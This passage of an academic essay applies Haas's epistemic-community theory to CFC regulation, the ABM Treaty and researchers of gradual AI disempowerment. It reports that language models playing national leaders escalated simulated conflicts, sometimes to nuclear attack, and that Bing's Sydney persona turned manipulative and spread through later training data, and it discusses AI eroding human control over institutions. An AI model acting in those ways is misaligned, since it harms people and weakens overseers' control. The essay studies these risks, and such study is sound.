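Haas's account depends on scientists having influenced DuPont, and critics have attacked this part most. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company was pursuing its economic interests. The 1978 spray ban had left American producers with too many factories and low prices, and the two most common CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also hard to make, which would keep out smaller competitors. But no customer would pay the higher price while ordinary CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

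DuPont's behaviour fits this explanation. It stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived the work in 1986. Its executives said the company had based its 1988 decision on science alone, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had effectively made its choice two years earlier. DuPont also knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules.

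Still, the commercial explanation is incomplete. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves say that European producers shared DuPont's long-term interest in substitutes. Yet the Europeans resisted for longer, and at first accepted limits only if output could keep growing. They were still selling CFCs for sprays, and their governments had not threatened them in the same way. According to Grundmann, US producers wanted the same rules for everyone after the spray ban, complaining that their European rivals had an unfair advantage. DuPont's commercial interest in an international treaty therefore depended on earlier American regulation, which Rowland and Molina had helped to bring about.

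In a weaker version of the commercial argument, some observers suspected that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were expiring. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents had played no part. The officials would probably have said this even if it were untrue, but the profit margins explain the decision well enough without the patents.

Haas credits some industry scientists with putting their findings above their company's immediate interest. They matter to this dispute, and Steed and McFarland are the obvious examples. In June 1986 they tested the effect of growing CFC production, using models similar to those in a 1985 international assessment, and found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They advised the company to accept a limit on CFCs, which it was still selling, and two years later to leave the CFC business almost entirely.

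The word "immediate" in Haas's sentence matters because by 1986 DuPont could see a longer-term profit in the advice, so Steed and McFarland were not asking it to sacrifice its long-term interests. A harder test would be a company scientist who gave the same advice when the company had no substitute to sell. The episode does show that shared validity tests can operate inside a firm. The two men used the same methods as outside researchers and got a similar answer, which made it hard for their managers to dismiss the finding as the work of activists.

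### Companies and the pace of the phase-out

Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, focuses more on the period after 1987. He argues that companies had "technological power" because they decided which substitutes to develop and how fast, which shaped governments' views of what was feasible. In his account, DuPont's 1988 announcement was itself a political event. The panel had not prescribed any policy, and the company could have defended the 50 percent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most of its customers did.

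The London negotiations support his argument. The European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. The German producer Hoechst had said it could manage an earlier date, but DuPont was doubtful about 1997. Governments settled on 2000. They set only a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible, for HCFCs, in which the chemical companies were investing heavily.

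But the companies wanted different things, which limited their power. The electronics industry had once described CFC-113 as essential. Then several large firms, including AT&T, found that they could clean circuit boards with other products or skip the cleaning, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. This was a setback for DuPont, which had counted on selling electronics firms a replacement. Refrigerator makers, who worked closely with the chemical companies, changed much more slowly.

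Falkner's argument is more convincing about timetables than about the decision to act at all, because companies had little reason to develop substitutes until someone had persuaded governments that CFCs were dangerous.

### Precaution and the choice of words

In *Ozone Discourses*, Karen Litfin questions whether agreement among scientists was what persuaded governments. She accepts that a small group of experts without much money or conventional power brought about the treaties. They did it partly by getting policymakers to think in generations instead of short political terms. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, says she finds the epistemic community approach only partly convincing because it neglects how people frame and interpret what they know. On this view, precaution did more than consensus to bring about the treaty.

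The dates support her argument. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Lawyers had also pushed regulators to act before the science was certain. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition drafted by the environmental attorney Alan Miller with compelling the EPA to draw up its plan for protecting the ozone layer.

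The disagreement between DuPont and the EPA in 1986 illustrates her point about framing. Both accepted that rising CFC production would damage the ozone layer. DuPont looked at the ozone loss expected from current emissions, saw no imminent hazard, and concluded that holding production steady would be enough. EPA officials looked at the chlorine, which would keep accumulating unless production fell by 85 percent. They disagreed about how much future risk to accept, a question that chemistry could not settle.

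Haas has a partial answer, because a preference for acting early is a principled belief in his sense, so an epistemic community can argue for precaution and still be one. But he cannot easily claim that the evidence led governments to a particular number. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) called the treaty an example of "science serving public policy". That seems fair if it means that scientists established the danger and negotiators chose how cautious to be.

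Haas's claim is therefore most defensible as a claim about timing. Without Molina and Rowland there would have been no spray ban in 1978, and DuPont would then have had less reason to want a treaty in 1986. The network's effect on how strict the limits became is harder to isolate, because the ozone hole, the companies and the campaigners were all adding to the pressure for stricter limits by the time governments tightened them.

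### An unusually manageable problem

The campaign worked. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom helped run the Montreal Protocol's institutions, report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. They expect stratospheric chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 levels around the middle of the century.

The circumstances of this success were very favourable, which matters to anyone hoping to repeat it with other problems. Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear solution that everyone can recognise, and contrasts it with climate change. Governments wanted less chlorine in the stratosphere, and scientists could measure whether they were getting it. Governments then used each chemical's ozone depletion potential to turn that aim into an allowance for each country. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment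 have no comparable measure.

Five companies in four countries dominated world production of CFCs, so a few governments could control most of the supply, and one company's change of mind could split the industry. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. A company that depended on them for most of its income would presumably have fought a ban much harder.

Finally, substitutes were available or within reach. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for less than two dollars a kilogram. CFCs were such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that buyers would barely notice the increase. Many users never needed the new chemicals, as about 85 percent of the old uses eventually gave way to different technologies, better containment or doing without. Consumers had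 begun this shift in 1975, when they bought roll-on deodorant.

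## How strategists spread the idea of nuclear arms control

Unlike ozone researchers, who could eventually check their forecasts against atmospheric measurements, the Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control could not test theirs, because no nuclear war took place. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against incoming missiles. To explain why two enemies would agree to stay exposed to each other's weapons, Adler traces an argument from American research institutes to Washington and then to Moscow. He later reprinted the study as a chapter of his book *Communitarian International Relations*.

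### Economists and physicists

The community included civilian strategists, many of them linked to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician and logician at RAND, wrote two influential reports on whether American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, used game theory to study conflicts in which both sides could lose, so that even enemies could gain from cooperating.

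Others were physicists who had worked on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War and had advised the government ever since. They did not oppose defence at first. In the early 1950s the government recruited at least twenty physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how to stop Soviet bombers, and they concluded that a defence was feasible and that the country should start on it promptly.

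Jerome Wiesner of MIT changed his mind later in the decade, while he was staff director of a government study of the nuclear threat. He recalled that the work convinced him no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war, because the Soviet Union could match whatever the United States built. President Eisenhower had reached a similar view, remarking that there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". Eisenhower's new science advisory committee included Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York, which gave the group regular access to the White House.

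Physicists who had recommended one kind of defence came to oppose another after studying it. This matters for Haas's distinction between experts and lobbyists because it suggests that analysis influenced the physicists' position.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

The strategists' central claim was that some weapons make war more likely because they give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. Their main example was missile defences.

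Suppose two hostile countries have 100 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 70 of the other's. The victim would still have 30 to fire at the attacker's cities. No sane leader would accept that, so neither country attacks.

West now builds a defence that can shoot down 30 missiles. If East fires everything it has, the defence achieves little:

100 − 30 = 70 missiles get through.

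But if West strikes first, East has only 30 missiles to fire back, and the defence can stop them all:

(100 − 70) − 30 = 0 missiles get through.

The shield is extremely useful to a country that attacks first but nearly useless to one that waits. East's leaders can work this out too, so in a crisis they may decide that they must fire while they still can. West's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to fire sooner. A war could therefore start even if neither government wants one. If East builds an identical shield, the danger grows, because whichever country fires first now escapes retaliation.

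The same numbers produce an arms race. East can restore its power to retaliate by building 30 more missiles:

(130 − 70) − 30 = 30 missiles get through.

West sees the new missiles and adds interceptors or missiles of its own. Both countries have spent a great deal of money and neither is safer. East cannot be sure how well West's shield works, so cautious planners will assume it works well. Even a defence that would fail in a real war could set off an arms race.

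Under the theory, each country should want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack and should leave its own cities undefended. Most senior American officers found such ideas "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted by Adler. Defending missile silos, unlike defending cities, could help, because more missiles would survive an initial attack, which would reduce the temptation to strike first.

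This argument assumes that there are two main opponents, that their leaders weigh the consequences of their actions, and that no defense can stop a full attack. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion may not hold.

### From a journal issue to the Pentagon

American officials had talked about disarmament since 1946 without expecting much to come of it. Saville Davis, a commentator of the time, described a habit of pretending to work for disarmament that the country's leaders did not want. Arms control was easier for them to accept because under it, two enemies could keep most of their weapons and avoid only the most dangerous ones.

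The strategists worked out the theory of arms control between about 1958 and 1960. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on it. The publisher quickly released an enlarged edition early in 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and printed more, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* also appeared that year.

By then John F. Kennedy was president and Wiesner was his science adviser. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon. The government created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 and set up a hotline to Moscow in 1963. The hotline fitted the strategists' view that accidental war was more a problem of information and decisions than of faulty machines.

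In 1969 Schelling told Congress that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion both for choosing weapons and for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. He was describing the success of his own ideas, so he was not a neutral witness, but he could point to budgets and negotiations as evidence.

The experts did not always get what they wanted. Under Lyndon Johnson, McNamara came to believe that an "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. He opposed a large missile defence, but Congress and the military pressed for one. In September 1967 he gave a speech that argued against a heavy system and ended by announcing a light one, supposedly to defend against China. The plan, called Sentinel, provided for fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

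The argument then became public. Scientists testified against Sentinel, and Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke out on such matters were against it. In 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components chiefly to protect missile silos. Nixon had political reasons to move the interceptors away from cities, but the new design also happened to suit the strategists' theory much better.

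### Through scientific meetings to Moscow

Arms control theory could have little effect until both the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it. When Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, the Westerners often expected, too optimistically, to persuade the other side by logic. A few years later, RAND researchers noted that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the technical approach to arms control.

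Interest in arms control grew after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that unintended war was a real danger. The experts could already reach their Soviet counterparts through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. In early 1964, at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence feeds an arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, named after the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

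Meanwhile, the Soviet government was building a missile defence. In November 1964 it paraded what appeared to be an anti-missile system, which Western analysts called Galosh. When Johnson and McNamara raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he replied that weapons are moral if they protect people but not if they kill them. Most people unfamiliar with the strategists' arguments would probably agree with him.

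Within five years his government had signed a treaty that contradicted his position. According to Adler, the United States had based its negotiations on its experts' ideas, so Soviet officials heard the same argument from American diplomats that Soviet scientists had been hearing from colleagues. The 1972 treaty banned a defence of the whole country but let each side have two defensive sites, one near its capital and one near a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Two years later the two governments reduced the limit to one site each.

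It is harder to show that the scientists changed Soviet minds than that they had the opportunity. Scholars cited by Adler disagree about when Soviet military doctrine began to shift. Michael MccGwire dates the change to the end of 1966, while Christopher Bluth points to a flurry of articles in 1964 and 1965. If Bluth is right, the debate began so soon after Udaipur that the meeting may not have caused it.

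### Models in place of a war, and factions in place of a consensus

Arms control experts had no data on nuclear wars in which both sides had the weapons, but engineers could test the equipment, such as how accurate a missile was or whether decoys fooled a radar. No test could show how a frightened leader would behave with ten minutes to decide. To predict that, the strategists relied on game theory and their own judgement.

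The combination was persuasive, probably because the physicists' knowledge of the equipment lent credibility to claims about human behaviour that physics could not support. Some contemporaries objected, including the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who attacked the strategists' detached, almost apolitical style in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Later critics denied that strategy had any scientific basis. In the experts' defence, Michael Brenner, whose study of the congressional hearings Adler quotes, wrote that they carefully separated questions for scientists from questions that called for subjective estimates, which is a reasonable standard for anyone who gives advice based on models.

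The community was also less united than Haas's definition might suggest. Adler describes it as several factions with common ground against their rivals. Some of the scientists wanted complete disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Others thought nuclear weapons would keep the peace for as long as both sides could retaliate. Both views implied that building missile defenses for American cities was a bad idea.

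Having opponents on both sides made the arms controllers look moderate. Their main rivals were strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, an idea William Borden had put forward as early as 1946. On the other side were campaigners for abolishing nuclear weapons, who had a quite different vision of peace but sometimes helped the arms controllers in practice.

The alliance had limits. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the standard books of 1961, later argued for missile defence. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called a 1964 article by Wiesner and York "an example of dirty pool" but later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. People could evidently support the treaty without belonging to the community, so it is harder to know how much credit the community deserves for it.

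### Cost, parity, protest and withdrawal

Cost is the simplest alternative explanation, but it does not explain why each government wanted a binding limit on the other's missile defences. These defences were expensive and might not have worked, so both governments had a reason not to build them. But cost alone would have led each to cancel its own programme and perhaps be glad if the other wasted its money. The strategists' theory explains why each wanted to limit the other, because it holds that the other side's defences are dangerous even if they are poor value for money.

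A second explanation is that the Soviet Union had caught up. By about 1970 the two countries had roughly equal forces, and Soviet leaders wanted to preserve that equality in a treaty. Adler accepts this and adds that the leaders also feared America's technological lead and the new missiles that could carry several warheads each, wanted better relations with the West, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. These motives explain why they wanted an agreement but not why it was about defences, since two countries can be equal with large defences as well as with small ones.

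Missiles with several warheads fit Adler's account less well. By the strategists' own reasoning they were dangerous, because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's before they were launched, but the agreements of 1972 did not limit them. The experts did influence governments, but governments accepted the part of the theory that suited them and ignored another part that was just as important.

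Public protest also weakened support for the Sentinel programme before the treaty talks began, as people living near the planned sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors there. Scientists helped to organise the opposition and supplied its arguments, so it is difficult to treat protest and expertise as separate causes. However, local objections can be met by moving a missile base, so a ban requires a further argument.

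The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, ten years after Adler published his study. President George W. Bush argued that it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. His argument challenged the theory's assumption of two main opponents. The withdrawal was also a victory for people who had never accepted the theory and had worked against it since at least the 1980s.

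The withdrawal shows that institutionalisation can be undone, but the rule had lasted thirty years and survived several crises. Later events are weak evidence for the action-reaction theory. No nuclear crisis followed directly, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences. An action-reaction theorist would have predicted something like that, although Putin had other reasons to say it. The wider arms control system has since weakened further, and New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

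### What carries over to military AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) draws three lessons from nuclear history. The first is that shared norms, once institutions support them, can slow the spread of a weapon. The second is that organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce even when nobody does anything unusual, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. An earlier paper, *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (Maas, 2018), used the same history to challenge two common assumptions, that an AI arms race is inevitable and that states will ignore calls for restraint when these conflict with their interests.

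Adler's case partly supports Maas on both points. The superpowers accepted a limit that their generals disliked, but they did so when it also suited them for other reasons, and they continued the arms race in the areas the treaty did not cover.

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory apply the comparison more directly in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They want AI researchers to define which military AI systems are destabilising and develop ways to verify limits on them, roughly as physicists did for missiles. They recommend that researchers learn how arms control specialists think, and cite Pugwash as a model for meetings.

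Some of their evidence, like the strategists', comes from models of a war that nobody has seen. In one experiment they describe, researchers told five language models, now long out of date, to act as the leaders of rival countries in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and nuclear attacks occurred in rare cases. A later study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour. Unlike the strategists, who could not run repeated tests on Khrushchev, researchers can at least run the actual software many times.

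Fujimoto and Benz's most interesting proposal is that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. An opaque automated force might start a war that nobody had chosen, so a government has reason to worry if a rival's army depends on machines that its own commanders cannot understand, even though it would normally welcome such a weakness. The strategists used the same logic when they advised wanting the enemy's missiles to be safe. To show what is at stake, Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

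If Maas is right about accidents, human control may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. An officer who has seconds to check a machine's recommendation may have formal authority but little real control. A treaty that only required a person to be present would not prevent this.

Verification is the biggest practical difference between nuclear and AI arms control. The ABM Treaty covered large radars and launchers, which satellites could see. When a later treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. They suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI, but they still want the hypothesis that computing power is linked to military risk to be tested. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory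 Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) also observes that AI is a poor fit for treaties that require capabilities states can define, limit and monitor.

Governments built nuclear missiles and could decide to stop, whereas private companies now lead the development of AI. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that AI's expert communities are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were.

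### A harm that no state intends

The comparison with arms control holds for structural risk because the strategists feared a war that neither government wanted, which would have come from the pressure each put on the other. That is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. Action-reaction arguments also apply to other areas where rivals copy each other. If one country hands decisions to AI because it is faster, others may feel they have to follow, even though all of them might prefer that nobody had.

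Arms control is a difficult model for preventing gradual disempowerment because governments may not fear disempowerment as they feared nuclear war. Soviet and American leaders both knew what a nuclear war would do to them and disagreed only about how to avoid it. The early steps of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, bring benefits to the governments that take them, such as cheaper administration or a stronger army. A government may even welcome a state that depends less on its citizens. It would then have no reason to agree with a rival on mutual restraint, or to ask experts how to do so.

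Structural AI risk also has no obvious equivalent of the interceptor. The strategists could name a machine, explain why it was dangerous and propose a limit on how many could be built. Much of the influence that people might lose to AI would be lost through ordinary purchases by firms and offices, most of them harmless individually. A limit seems easiest to state for military command, for example that no AI system may order a nuclear launch. Such a rule would be worth having, but it would not address AI's influence on the economy and culture.

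The precedent is more encouraging on unity. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reports that some scholars, including Maas, doubted that experts on military AI were coherent enough to match the community behind the ABM Treaty. He also thinks a ban on autonomous weapons may be harder to argue for because of the lack of data on the harm they do. Neither problem stopped the arms controllers. They had no data on nuclear war and disagreed about whether nuclear weapons should exist, but they agreed on what made a first strike tempting and what governments should do about it next.

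## Whether researchers of structural AI risk share beliefs and a policy aim

Several writers have asked whether people who work on AI share beliefs and a policy aim, as the arms controllers did. Their answers differ, partly because each considered a different group.

### Verdicts on the wider AI field

In 2020 Belfield gave the most favourable answer, arguing that the "AI community" largely fitted Haas's definition of an epistemic community, with recognised expertise, strong shared causal beliefs and common policy projects. He could point to successes such as an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and ethics guidelines that a group of 52 experts had written for the European Commission.

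Belfield's verdict looks generous. He asserts that the community shares causal beliefs without setting out what they are, and he counts campaigners and ordinary technology workers as members, mixing kinds of people that Haas carefully separated. One of his main examples also has a simpler explanation. In 2018 Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after some 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Belfield himself points out that AI specialists were scarce and expensive, so Google had a reason to keep them happy whether or not they were right. He expected the community to keep its access to decision-makers but was unsure that it would stay cohesive as the subject became more political.

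Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the "epistemic culture" of a narrower group, the people who work on AI safety. An epistemic culture consists of the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found a coherent community whose moral convictions and claims about AI are closely connected. This would not disqualify the group under Haas's definition, which requires shared values as well as shared explanations. But the connection makes the claims harder for outsiders to judge, because someone who rejects the values may reasonably wonder how much they influenced the findings.

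Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes Ahmed and colleagues' view that the spread of the AI safety community's members across industry, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". Frazier, a law professor, is less sure that this input achieves much. He notes that an open letter from industry leaders calling for a moratorium on AI development made headlines but did not slow development. He thinks people belong to the community because they share concerns, which range from human extinction to the worsening of existing social problems.

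Frazier wanted to see whether the community could mobilise popular support. That test suits a social movement, but an epistemic community could persuade ministers without such support. His description of the community is more useful than the test. People who share a concern may disagree about its cause, and they can then agree on little advice.

### A small group with a busy calendar

Researchers who study structural risk are a much smaller group, and many have gathered around Kulveit and colleagues' January 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. Its six authors worked at places as different as Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and the forecasting company Metaculus. That July, four of them organised a workshop alongside a large machine learning conference (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence,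 is roughly AI that can do any mental task people can. The workshop's thirteen speakers included a political scientist, a legal scholar and the head of an AI research company.

A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed the economist Anton Korinek and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who was to speak about resisting disempowerment. The third took place in Berkeley in May 2026. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers wanted to discuss how political systems might adapt once they no longer need people, what roles AI systems might take in society, and where values will come from when people are not the only source of ideas.

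About 35 people either wrote the 2025 paper or appear on the three lists of speakers. Most of the communities in Haas's special issue were no larger than that, so the group is large enough to qualify. But giving a talk does not make someone a member, and some speakers spoke in order to disagree. Haas suggests looking for names that recur, and hardly any do apart from those of the people who wrote the paper. The core is probably closer to half a dozen people, with a few dozen others who find the question interesting.

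Interest has spread beyond them. In April, different organisers held the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) at ICLR, another machine learning conference. In October the idea reached a national audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". The editors still assumed that the idea would be new to readers nearly two years after the paper appeared.

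### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin their causal argument with ordinary economic life, using coffee as one example. Farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them strangers acting for their own gain, get a cup of coffee to a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. She can influence this system on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting a brand, but most of her influence takes no effort. Companies need her labour and her custom, so they make things she wants. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. The paper's central claim is that governments and cultures also serve people largely because they need people.

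AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may eventually do those too. A company that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to a rival that did not. Software can be copied quickly, whereas training an employee takes years, and employers don't have to provide a minimum wage or social security for a program. Young people who expect a skill to lose its value may not learn it, which would make the change happen sooner.

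The same logic applies to the state. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending and $10 billion from AI companies. A general strike would cripple it, so it has a good reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If $90 billion came from AI companies instead, the same strike would cost it at most a tenth of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people. Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not.

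Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas as well. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

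Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A remedy can also do damage. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they get it from a state that no longer relies on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than today but unable to change where their society is going.

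The argument's strength depends mostly on whether institutions serve people because they need them. The comparison with oil states gives the political part some support. Pensioners are an awkward case, because politicians court them even though they no longer work. A defender could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in a state that still needs those workers. Another objection is that people could keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that replace them. The paper counters this with researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but still lost its power to entrepreneurs.

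### Collapse or comfortable irrelevance

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University had already proposed a gradual route to catastrophe, which she calls the accumulative hypothesis. As *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises it, AI causes many moderate harms at once: manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None is fatal alone, but together they wear down a society's ability to cope with shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

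Researchers often group the two accounts together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats them as one route, in which disruptions pile up until a critical event, and gives the example of people who lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to live. Both accounts describe slow processes that involve several parts of society and do not require a power-seeking AI system.

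Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about what a bad sign would look like. In Kasirzadeh's account things go visibly wrong, so a stable, prosperous country full of AI would be evidence that the danger was passing. For Kulveit and colleagues, such a country might be well on its way to disempowerment. This needs no triggering event, because everything can keep working for somebody, or something, other than the population. Both accounts would lead a government to reduce each harm and build up reserves against shocks, but the second would also require it to ask whether its well-functioning services still needed people.

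*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the 2025 argument by identifying governments' short-sightedness as the primary mechanism of disempowerment. In this account, AI systems that select the news favour vivid crises over slow problems, and institutions move their money and best analysts to whatever is in the headlines. The people who could have planned ahead leave. Human judgement comes to look slow and expensive, so officials hand over more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody has the skill to take them back. But competition between firms or states could drive people out of even those institutions that planned ahead well, so ending short-sightedness would not necessarily prevent disempowerment.

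### The missing resistance

Most of these accounts include few people who object, which is the main complaint of Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He finds that feedback only makes matters worse in both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that societies also push back, and that leaving this out makes it seem that technology develops by itself and people merely receive it.

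He lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People react to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a belief that AI will destroy jobs can provoke opposition before it has destroyed many.
- Opponents organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.
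- Countries differ. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protection may soften the loss of jobs, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Neither is likely to follow the American path exactly.
- Some people become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it. The two groups could become political enemies.

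A strong enough reaction may redirect or stop AI development before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the supposed moment when AI begins to escape human control.

Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have replied, but their paper contains parts of an answer. They do address restraining forces, in a section arguing that the checks states, markets and cultures place on each other can backfire. They expect surveillance and automated police to stop protests early, before they become a revolt. They also worry that countries which hold back from AI will fall behind, leaving the most power with the states whose people have lost the most influence.

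These answers work best if AI already runs the institutions when people resist. Jedlička's protesters could act much sooner, while the police are still human and strikes are still disruptive. But the history he cites only partly supports his argument, because by his own account the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The main disagreement is about whether people will organise while they still have leverage. He accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them, so the disagreement is smaller than the tone of his paper might suggest.

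If warnings about AI can prompt a reaction that prevents the harm they describe, an influential epistemic community would help make its own forecast wrong. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope for this, since they say it is still possible to intervene.

Researchers of structural AI risk partly meet Haas's condition that members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs. They broadly accept that institutions may replace people through a series of steps that each make sense locally. They do not agree on which step matters most, so they could not yet tell a minister which policy would help most.

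### Governing a country and driving a car

Shared values look easier to establish, since hardly anyone says in public that people should lose control of their future. A dispute in November 2026 showed how much disagreement this public agreement can hide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Castro's (2026) summary of her report, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, some people at the AI company Anthropic believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke against giving up control.

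Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's coverage, lists driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish as his examples of tasks where more freedom for AI is often desirable. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

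Four heads of AI businesses all said that people should stay in charge. They might differ over when giving AI a task becomes letting it govern, and the theory of gradual disempowerment implies that nobody will notice when that happens. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is a task by Amodei's standard. But if AI does most of the work of designing more powerful AI, the people nominally in charge may find it harder to change direction. Amodei seems aware of this, since he also said that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits.

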